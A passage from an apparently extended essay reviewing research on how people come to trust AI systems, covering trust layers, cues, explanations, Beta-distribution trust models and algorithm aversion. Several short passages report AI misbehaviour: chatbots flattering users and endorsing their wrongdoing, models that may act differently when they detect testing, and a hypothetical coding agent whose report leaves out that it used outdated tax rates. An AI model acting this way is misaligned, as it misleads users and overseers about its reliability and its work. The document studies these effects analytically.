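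Age is an even weaker guide to trust. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that younger people tend to view technology more positively. Everett and colleagues, however, find that meta-analyses disagree about the effects of age and gender or detect none. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, young Americans were more negative about AI than adults overall. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

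Grace is outgoing and usually likes new software. On her first night with the triage tool, before she has seen it succeed or fail, her trust depends largely on this disposition.

### Situational trust

Situational trust comes from circumstances, both external, such as the task and its risks, and internal, such as the user's mood or tiredness. At ten in the evening, Grace has two patients waiting, and she compares each of the tool's suggestions with her own assessment. By three in the morning, she has fourteen waiting and accepts most suggestions immediately.

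The Air Force paper cites evidence that people under a heavy workload may over-trust a system because they have no attention left to monitor it. Whether Grace trusts the tool more at three than at ten depends on how trust is defined. In the incremental model, she has gained simple trust, with lack of time as a contingent cause. On Lee and See's definition, her attitude may be the same as before, and only her reliance has increased. Loi and colleagues' formula can't be used to settle the question, because the queue has changed the context. A hospital that recorded only how often she overruled the tool couldn't tell whether she now thought better of it or was just too busy to disagree.

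Higher risk generally makes people more reluctant to rely on automation. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of research up to the mid-2010s, Lewis, Sycara and Walker add that people who have lost trust in a system take longer to start using it again when the risk is high. In a University of South Australia study of nearly 2,000 people in 20 countries, reported by InfrastructureNews, most people trusted AI less for matters such as medical decisions than for music suggestions. But people with poor statistical literacy or little familiarity with AI were as likely to trust it for critical decisions as for trivial ones.

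Self-confidence matters because people who don't rely on a machine must often rely on themselves. Lewis and colleagues describe early research in which operators chose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own skill, and manual control otherwise. A later study with a more automated system did not find this pattern. Research cited in the Air Force paper suggests that knowledge of the task also matters. People were reluctant to use an algorithm that predicted students' grades, but over-trusted one that classified software repositories, a task for which they may have lacked the skills. An experienced triage nurse might likewise overrule the tool about a chest pain but defer to it about a rare blood disorder, where she is less able to catch its errors.

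According to the Air Force paper, people in a good mood explore a machine's features more, and positive emotions can soften the effect of its errors. A bad first experience is hard to overcome because it leaves the user with a negative picture of the system. If Grace first uses the tool at the end of an exhausting shift and it makes a mistake, she may judge it more harshly than a rested colleague would.

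### Learned trust

Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system or similar systems. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir divide it into *initial* learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and *dynamic* learned trust, which forms during use.

Before Grace's first shift with the tool, a colleague tells her that it often underestimates fevers in infants. The warning could make her trust more stable. Lewis and colleagues report that faults do not necessarily reduce trust if people know about them in advance, perhaps because this makes the system more predictable. Long experience with other machines can also affect trust. In a 1996 study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

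Once Grace starts using the tool, each success or failure can change her trust. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), observed such changes in an experiment with 49 students. Over several rounds, each student lent money to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who ran a virtual maze to earn more. The partner promised to return the loan with half of the earnings, kept the promise for three rounds, and then returned too little for two. The students' trust rose at first and fell sharply when the partner broke the promise.

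How much a student's trust changed also depended on how trusting the student was in general. Hoff and Bashir expected disposition to matter most before someone has used a system, and the Air Force paper likewise predicts that disposition will matter less as information accumulates. Disposition could lose its direct influence and still affect how people interpret new evidence, which would explain Gibson and colleagues' result. But the experiment was small, and its questionnaires measured trust in people rather than in machines. The two tendencies are only moderately correlated, at about 0.45 in English research that Everett and colleagues cite.

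After a month, all three layers influence what Grace does with a feverish infant at three in the morning. The queue and her liking for software incline her to accept the tool's suggestion. Her colleague's warning, and two cases in which she saw it come true, incline her to examine the child herself. The model identifies these influences but has no rule for combining them, so it cannot predict which will prevail.

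### Chatbots and what later models add

The triage tool has one job, like most of the machines in the older research. A general chatbot fits the model less well. Lee and See's idea of purpose depends on designers having an intended use in mind. If Grace asks a chatbot about a drug dose, a rota and her mortgage, knowing its purpose does little to help her decide which answer to trust most. Functional specificity is also harder to achieve. A pilot can learn how far to trust each of an autopilot's limited set of modes, but a chatbot has no such set. Its answers also depend on how Grace words her questions, so she creates part of the situation herself.

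Everett and colleagues warn that findings about older automation may go out of date. They propose six principles instead of a single model of influences. Three are that users base their trust in AI on what they infer from limited signs, that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct, and that trust concerns morality as well as performance. The other three are that trust varies with the particular system, the individual, and the individual's motives.

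The principle about morality matters especially for chatbots. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns reliability and ability, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. People question the sincerity of a chatbot that states falsehoods fluently, though few would question a smoke alarm's. In one meta-analysis, performance predicted trust in general algorithms and automated vehicles better than it predicted trust in social robots and chatbots. Lee and See's "purpose" covers part of moral trust, but it concerns why designers built a machine, while a user may judge how honest the chatbot itself seems.

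Motives are a larger addition to the three-layer model. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. In another study, people cheated more in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Such motives could count as part of the situation in the model. But Hoff and Bashir asked what makes an operator trust a system while pursuing a goal, and these people may rely on the system because it lets them avoid responsibility, so a more accurate system would not necessarily suit them better.

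The Air Force paper keeps the three layers and explains in more detail how a person's traits affect trust and reliance. Traits can stand in for information when a user knows little about a system, change how she interprets what she learns, or affect her behaviour directly. For example, someone who enjoys hard thinking may study a system's output whether or not she distrusts it. Another trait, all-or-none thinking, is the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Two nurses could see the same mistake, and only the one with this belief would stop using the tool.

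The paper also classifies attitudes by how positive they are and how much mental effort goes with them:

| | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | Curiosity | Suspicion |
| **Moderate effort** | Calibrated trust | Calibrated distrust |
| **Low effort** | Complacency | Under-reliance |

This corrects a weakness in measuring trust only by how much people monitor a system. If Grace spends ten minutes reading the tool's explanation of a case, she may suspect the tool is wrong or want to know how it works. Both take time, but only suspicion implies that she is withholding trust. However, the classification is a set of hypotheses that the paper does not test. It also seems too neat in places, since a user could have well-calibrated trust in a simple alarm with hardly any effort.

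### Negative opinions and heavy use

Public surveys come closest to measuring disposition across a population because they ask many people about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Wording affects these figures, because fewer people report a positive view when a survey offers a middle answer.

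Yet people use AI heavily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. That is several times the population of the United States, so most of those users are outside the population Roser's surveys describe. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that Americans too are using AI more than ever while viewing it negatively.

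One explanation is that people rely on AI without trusting it, like the shoppers in Baier's example. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study that gives this some support. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Unlike a comparison of opinion polls with user numbers, the study measured trust and reliance in the same people. But it found only that they trusted AI less, so it doesn't show that people rely on AI without any trust.

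The other explanation is that general attitudes are poor predictors of trust in a particular tool. Lee and See note that how much someone trusts people in general is not reliably related to how much they trust a specific person. Lewis and colleagues cite limited evidence that the same is true of automation, so an operator may be inclined to trust machines and still have very little trust in one of them. People can also be wary of AI in general but trust a particular tool. In the Bentley-Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Someone who expects job losses and distrusts businesses' use of AI could still have good reason to trust a chatbot to correct her grammar.

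Trust reported in surveys also depends on the application. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI, which includes chatbots. People may therefore say they trust healthcare AI more while using chatbots far more often.

I think the second explanation accounts for more of the gap between opinions and use. The Pew question measures concern about AI, which is not the same as distrust of a product. Weekly use doesn't show much reliance either, since a person may ask a chatbot for a birthday poem or check everything it tells her. Both explanations could still be true of the same person on different tasks. To separate them, researchers would have to survey people on what they think of AI in general and how much they trust one tool for one task, then record how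 often they follow its answers without checking.

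## How users judge whether an AI is trustworthy

A nurse cannot directly observe how trustworthy a triage tool is, so she has to infer it from cues such as its past answers, its tone, a colleague's opinion or a certificate. Her temperament and the length of her queue also affect how much she trusts the tool, but they are not evidence of how good it is. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that the models of Mayer and colleagues and of Lee and See start from the trustor's perceptions and don't describe how those perceptions form. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model is meant to fill that gap.

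### From a system's properties to a user's belief

The model adapts older psychological work on how people judge each other. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may decide that he is an extravert, although she can only see the clothes and hear the talk. The psychologist David Funder argued that such judgements are accurate only under four conditions, which Schlicker and colleagues apply to AI:

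- **Relevance:** the cue varies with how trustworthy the system is.
- **Availability:** the user can get at the cue.
- **Detection:** she notices it.
- **Utilization:** she interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

Relevance and availability depend on the system and the people who supply it. Detection and utilization depend on the user.

A system's actual trustworthiness also depends partly on the user. In the model, it is how well the system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task. A diagnostic tool with 85% accuracy may be trustworthy for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who demands 95%. Perceived trustworthiness, which is close to what Ferrario and colleagues call reflective trust, is the user's view of how well the system meets her standards. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to a checklist on which she ticks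 some requirements, crosses out others and leaves some blank because she doesn't know whether the system meets them.

Under this definition, a user can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it, an awkward consequence that the paper accepts. Lower standards may be sensible for someone who expects machines to be nearly perfect. But lowering them doesn't improve the system, just as the indebted family's lack of alternatives didn't make the babysitter they hired any better.

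### One app, misjudged in four ways

Suppose Leila, who has dark skin, wants an app that checks photos of moles for signs of skin cancer and is right at least 90% of the time. The app she is considering is right for 95% of moles on light skin and 80% of moles on dark skin (Schlicker and colleagues use these figures in a similar example). The app therefore fails her standard, but there are several ways she could come to believe that it meets it.

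Someone using an app to classify moles may have only irrelevant cues to judge it by, such as an elegant design and a famous brand. Any company with enough money can have both, even if its app is inaccurate.

A relevant cue may also exist but be unavailable to users. The company has measured accuracy separately for light and dark skin but publishes only the overall figure. If nine in ten of its test photographs showed light skin, the overall figure is 93.5%, well above Leila's standard.

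If the company does publish both figures, it may put them behind a faint link at the bottom of a settings page. The cue is then available, but she does not detect it.

Finally, she may find the 80% figure and give it too little weight. She is more impressed that the app correctly classified three moles a dermatologist had already examined than by the company's tests on thousands of strangers. But an app with 80% accuracy has a 51% chance of getting three moles in a row right, and one with 95% accuracy has an 86% chance, so three successes hardly help her distinguish between the two. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than large-scale test results did.

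Leila ends up with the same false belief in each case, and a questionnaire would measure the same level of trust, but the remedies differ. Publishing more data won't help if she never opens the page. If she reads it but gives more weight to her own experience with three moles, making the page clearer won't help either.

The model doesn't predict which failure is most common or how much weight people give to each cue. To find out, researchers have to vary one cue at a time and measure how trust changes.

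### Conversational style

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* argues that developers should use a cue only if it reflects a system's ability, its intended purpose or how soundly it works. A friendly tone reflects none of these, because a developer can give the same tone to a good system or a bad one.

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, reports an experiment on whether people trust a chatty system more even when it is wrong. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and randomly varied how conversational the assistant's style was. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), each participant sent the assistant one prompt from a prepared set, received false information, and rated the assistant's credibility.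 One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

Participants found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. People are less likely to think of this assumption when a reply is chatty. It may be reasonable to drop the assumption after a lively conversation, but that doesn't make the claims about ginger more likely to be true.

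The experiment also varied the verification tools participants had. Some had none, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was optional for some and required for the rest. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, including nearly half of those who had a choice, and the icon alone did not lower it. This makes sense because a permanent warning is the same whether the answer is true or false, whereas a check gives the user evidence about that particular answer.

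People who click by choice may be more sceptical to begin with, so requiring the click is a fairer test of the tool. A more important limit for judging the effect of style is that every participant received false information, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more inclined to believe both. If it just makes people more inclined to believe, it would help those who wrongly doubt a good system.

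In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools available. Some users always checked and others never did, and whether someone checked depended mainly on the user. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may partly be because careful people consult more sources. An optional fact-checking button will probably be least useful to people who never check.

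### Confident wording and length

A fluent answer may contain no sign of how likely it is to be right. Before it produces an answer, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and these probabilities can be a fairly good guide to its accuracy, but users normally see only the text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with its explanations, and to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, which the participants could not see.

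They used two measures. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The other measure, *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. A user can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 55% of the time and a user gives every answer a 55% chance of being correct, her calibration error is zero, but her AUC is 0.5 because she can't tell which answers to reject.

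On calibration, the participants did worse than the models did. For the exam questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. On discrimination, they were only slightly better than chance:

| Model that gave the answers | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

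The overestimation is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have been overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities did distinguish between them on the same questions.

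In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated a degree of certainty without giving reasons.

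The participants misused length as a cue, but they understood plain statements of doubt. They struggled with ordinary answers mainly because the models' wording didn't convey the models' probabilities, a failure of availability. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's probability, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

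These models are old, and their accuracy does not show how accurate current models are. But it is readers who mistake length for quality, so better models would not necessarily stop them from doing so.

### Flattery

Users find agreement an especially attractive cue. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, a system's tendency to approve of its user's actions and self-image. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

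The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. In the most popular human reply, the commenter explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the asker's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. After a single conversation, those who had the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In this experiment and another that used imagined conflicts, flattery raised trust in the model's capability by 6 to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9%. Participants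 were also 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again.

Flattery is poor evidence that a user behaved well, because a flattering model would say "You did nothing wrong" even if the user were in the wrong. Yet participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who asks about a mole can eventually compare the answer with a laboratory result, but there is no such test for whether she owes her sister an apology.

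In another experiment, 801 people read replies that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery changed their judgement just as much. So distrusting a source because it is an AI does not necessarily protect people from its influence.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval. They have no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from participants resenting the critical model rather than liking the flattering one. Either way, users trust a system less when it criticizes them honestly.

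Cheng and colleagues also varied tone. Unlike in the results on conversational style, a warm, human-like manner did not by itself significantly raise trust, nor did it significantly change participants' judgement of the conflict. The effect of warmth may depend on what people are asking about, since Liao and Sundar's participants were judging factual claims about health and these participants were judging behaviour. Approval affected trust in both imagined and real conflicts.

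The cues people use to judge whether an AI is trustworthy can also become less reliable over time, because developers train models partly on what users rate highly. Users rate flattery highly, so training on their ratings may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving its advice.

### Attributed minds

Many people think chatbots may have some sort of inner life, and how a company describes its product can encourage this belief. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people either watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to the models.

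Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who see a mind in a chatbot also follow its advice more. They asked 410 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 mental states. Some of these states, such as reasoning and memory, belong to intelligence, and others, such as fear and happiness, to what psychologists call experience. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they were told was ChatGPT's choice. These choices came from earlier participants so that the researchers could control them.

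People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice much more often. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often, and there was strong evidence that those who attributed more consciousness to it did not take its advice more often. But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). A survey of stated trust and a record of advice-taking would therefore have supported opposite conclusions about whether seeing AI as human-like makes people trust it.

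The participants seem to have used the cue sensibly, since a capacity for fear does not help in comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany. The result might be different for advice about grief, where people may value a listener who can feel. The study also measured the traits people already attributed to ChatGPT and did not change them, so it cannot show whether seeing ChatGPT as intelligent leads people to take its advice or good experiences with its advice lead them to see it as intelligent.

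Even with the sensible cue, participants' accuracy hardly changed after they saw the advice, which was right 62% of the time, about as often as they were on their own. Believing that a system is generally intelligent does not help people spot its mistakes.

### When an explanation is a reason to trust

Explanations look like a better cue because they seem to concern how the system reached its result. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) use the idea of paradigmatic trust and the view of trust as reduced monitoring to argue that explainability fosters trust only if it meets two conditions. It must help justify the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, and this justified belief must help cause her to rely on the system without monitoring it.

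Suppose a dermatologist uses the mole app, which highlights the parts of each photograph that most affected its result. Over several months she sees that it usually highlights irregular borders and uneven colour, which matter medically, and not the ruler beside the mole. If because of this she stops re-examining every mole the app classifies as harmless, the highlighting has met both conditions, since her belief is justified and she monitors the app less. If she finds the highlighting convincing but still re-examines every mole, her belief is justified but she has not reduced her monitoring. A patient who skips her appointment because the highlighted photograph looks scientific has reduced her monitoring without a justified belief.

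An explanation can justify the belief that a system is trustworthy only if it would have been different, or less convincing, had the system been wrong. Suppose the app is right about 80% of Leila's moles, and she finds its explanation convincing for 90% of the right results and 30% of the wrong ones. When she is convinced, the chance that the result is right rises to 92% (0.72 ÷ 0.78). But if she finds the explanations equally convincing for right and wrong results, the chance stays at 80%. If she doesn't realize this and still assumes the 90% and 30% figures, she will expect about one in 13 of the results that convince her to be wrong, when the actual rate is one in five.

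A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can therefore be worse than none. If the app classifies a melanoma as harmless without giving a reason, Leila may feel uneasy and see a doctor. If it adds three fluent sentences about the mole's symmetry and even colour, she may stay at home. An explanation should help her decide when to check, but this one removes the doubt that would have prompted her to. The long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had a similar fault, since they raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

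In ordinary speech, a misleading explanation that wins users over has fostered trust, but by Ferrario and Loi's stricter definition it has not. Anyone who adopts their definition can't show that an explanation works merely by showing that trust went up. The standard resembles Jacovi and colleagues' distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust. It also allows a good explanation to lower trust, for example by revealing that the app has been relying on the ruler.

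Explanations also take time to read, and reading them is a form of monitoring. An engineer whose job application had gone through an AI system objected in an interview that people with time to review the explanations would have made the decision themselves. This objection is fair when every answer needs a separate review, but too pessimistic when a few careful reviews can justify many later decisions, as in the dermatologist's case.

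### Other people's judgements

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed the engineer and 13 other people for *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*. Seven of the 14 were practitioners who develop or manage AI systems, and seven were "decision subjects", people affected by a decision someone made with the help of AI. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that other people influence trust in AI more than a system's features do.

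In interviews, practitioners said that clients who trust the development team may trust a system before it exists. One practitioner expected new users to trust his company's product after hearing that 90% of its 10,000 users found the AI's feedback "very interesting". Decision subjects also had to consider the people using the system. One applicant said that his trust in a system was linked to his trust in its users, and that they should at least disclose that they were using it. Many interviewees valued certification, but several decision subjects said that its effect depended on who issued the certificate.

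Fourteen interviews can reveal such routes but can't measure how much each contributes. The researchers recruited partly among colleagues and friends, and five of the seven decision subjects discussed job applications. A job applicant may never see the system that ranks her, so she has little choice but to judge it by the employer. The finding probably applies less to someone who uses a chatbot every day and can see its answers.

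In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, an opinion or certificate of this kind is a *secondary cue*, because it comes from someone else's assessment of the system. Secondary cues save effort, and few users could do without them. But each person in the chain judges by their own standards and passes on only part of what they know. The mole app's developer might report its overall accuracy to a certification body, which approves the app. A clinic might then buy it because it shortens waiting times. Even if no one has lied to her, Leila might take the clinic's choice as proof that the app works on her skin, which no one has assessed.

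Large numbers of endorsements can mislead. If 9,000 people like a system because it is fluent, their opinions all rest on the same weak cue, so the count gives a newcomer only weak evidence that the system is trustworthy. Feedback can also be very interesting without being correct.

Formal tests avoid some of these problems, because a laboratory or government institute can try thousands of cases and knows what to look for. Users rarely read the results, but they hear about them through news reports, employers and regulators. The results are useful evidence only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

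Users also judge a system by what it reports about its own work, so a report that leaves out an obstacle withholds evidence relevant to that judgment. Suppose a coding agent can't find the file of current sales tax rates and finishes the job with last year's. Priya, the engineer, could still discover this by reading the code. Tom, the shop owner, can't read code and has only the agent's report to go by. If it doesn't mention the missing file, he has no reason to suspect that his customers are paying the wrong tax.

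## How trust changes with use, error and correction

Learned trust develops through a loop. People rely on a system, the results change what they believe about it, and that belief affects whether they rely on it or check it next time. Suppose Tom's coding agent uses last year's tax rates and doesn't report it. If Tom never finds out, he will count the job as a success and trust the agent at least as much next time. If he does find out, he will probably trust it less and ask someone to check its next change.

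McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, describe this loop for people who work with the same AI over a long period. They divide the work into episodes, such as one in which an AI monitoring a stream of data reports a reading it can't identify and a person investigates. The result and the person's trust both carry over into the next episode. McGrath and colleagues expect close monitoring to help build appropriate trust early on and to become less necessary later. Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model already included feedback loops, but researchers who tested it mostly left them out.

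Feedback stops correcting a user's trust if she never checks the system's answers, because she may not learn of its errors. The same happens if she never relies on the system, because she doesn't learn of its successes. Someone who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer in 2023 can't judge from her own experience whether they have improved.

People discover some errors without checking for them. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of an elderly person whose home robot announces a medical appointment, and who learns on arriving at the doctor's office that the doctor had rescheduled. A sales tax error may go unnoticed until an inspector visits. Bad advice can also happen to do no harm. If the chatbot omits a warning about ibuprofen and the woman feels fine the next day, she will probably trust it more.

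### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences with a system and β for bad ones. It predicts the person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the total that is good:

trust = α / (α + β)

A person's trust in a system can be modelled as α / (α + β), the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expects before using the system. The weights differ between people, and a failure can weigh more than a success.

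Suppose Priya starts using a coding agent with α = 4 and β = 2, and gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3:

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After five successes | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| After one failure | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| After 14 more successes | 23 | 5 | 0.82 |

One failure lowers Priya's trust by more than the previous five successes raised it, and she needs another 14 successes to regain the trust she lost. If the failure came after 100 successes instead of five, her trust would fall much less, from 0.98 to 0.95.

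This stability is a disadvantage if the system changes. Suppose that after Priya's 100 successes the developer releases an update, and the agent now gets every second job wrong. After ten more jobs her trust is still 0.87, while that of a new user who started with the same level of trust as she did and saw only those ten jobs would be 0.35. Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays constant, so the model isn't meant for systems that developers keep updating.

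With a constant success rate r, and weights w_s for successes and w_f for failures, trust eventually settles at:

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Priya's trust settles at 0.75. If this number is her estimate of how often the agent succeeds, it will stay too low no matter how long she uses the agent. If it also reflects how much an error harms her, it may be reasonable for her to weight failures more heavily.

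The model also assumes that the user sees the result of every task. Suppose another user has Priya's weights but notices only half of the agent's failures and counts the rest as successes. Her trust settles at 0.86, which is closer to the true success rate than Priya's, because her overreaction to the failures she sees partly offsets the ones she misses. Tom notices no failures, so his trust approaches 1.

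Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also had automated threat detection that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each person reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten reports and one further report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did.

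The model did not fit the people Guo and Yang call "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, or "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. A disbeliever whose opinion of a system is too low can't correct it by using the system more. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it provides little evidence about trust over months of use.

*TIP* (2023) extends the model to people who hear about a robot from a teammate, including people who have never used it themselves. It assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, but a teammate who missed the robot's mistakes would sincerely recommend it.

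### What kind of system the user thinks it is

In Guo and Yang's model, only successes and failures change trust. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, instead start from what a person thinks the system is. She has several possible pictures of how it works and what it is for, and she considers some more likely than others. She also has an idea of how someone should do the task, from which she forms the contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, that she expects the system to meet. Her trust rises with the probability, in her view, that it will do so:

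P(contract met) = Σ P(contract met | picture) × P(picture)

Suppose Jonas, who tests everything his coding agent writes, thinks the agent is equally likely to be the kind that looks up current tax rates or the kind that uses rates from its training. He gives the first kind a 95% chance of getting a tax fix right and the second kind 45%, so his overall estimate is 70%. Then he sees the agent open the file of current rates. He thinks the first kind would do this nine times in ten and the second kind one time in ten, so he is now 90% sure that he has the first kind. His estimate that the fix is right rises to 90% before he has found out whether it works.

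Zahedi and colleagues add a rule for reliance, under which a person accepts the system's work if accepting it has a higher expected value than turning it down. If a correct fix gains Jonas $150, a faulty one costs him $500 and turning one down costs $20 of his time, accepting is worth −$45 when he estimates a 70% chance that the fix is correct and $85 when he estimates 90%. He would turn the fix down at 70% and accept it at 90%, so what he saw is enough to change his decision. They define his trust as appropriate if his estimate equals the agent's real chance of meeting the contract.

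They tested some of these ideas on 123 people, who played technology buyers deciding whether to recommend a robot. Participants read about the robot, filled in a trust questionnaire, watched a video of it at work and filled in the questionnaire again. There were three scenarios, each with a favourable and an unfavourable video:

| What the video was about | Favourable video | Unfavourable video | Trust after unfavourable video |
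|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Robot lifts a heavy block | Robot fails to lift it | Fell |
| Process | Robot puts the nearest suitable block in a bowl | Robot clears away other blocks to reach one underneath | Rose |
| Purpose | Robot helps the participant's friend win a contest | Robot helps the friend's rival | Fell slightly, perhaps by chance |

All three favourable videos raised trust. The robot that took the clumsy route also gained trust, probably because people saw that it could do the job. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that how a robot does a task affects trust less than whether it succeeds.

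The small effect of helping the rival is harder to interpret. None of the 15 questions was about whose side the robot was on, and those on "purpose" were mostly about whether participants had faith that it would complete its task. Only 18 people saw the video in which the robot helped the rival. The experiment tested only whether trust rose or fell, so it gives no evidence that people combine probabilities according to the formula.

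### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people react strongly to a machine's errors predates today's chatbots and comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its five experiments, people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

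People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it did better than the human forecasters in every experiment. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and the model did better for 83% of them. Even that 83% chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

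In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Many participants ended up about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most of them chose the human over the model.

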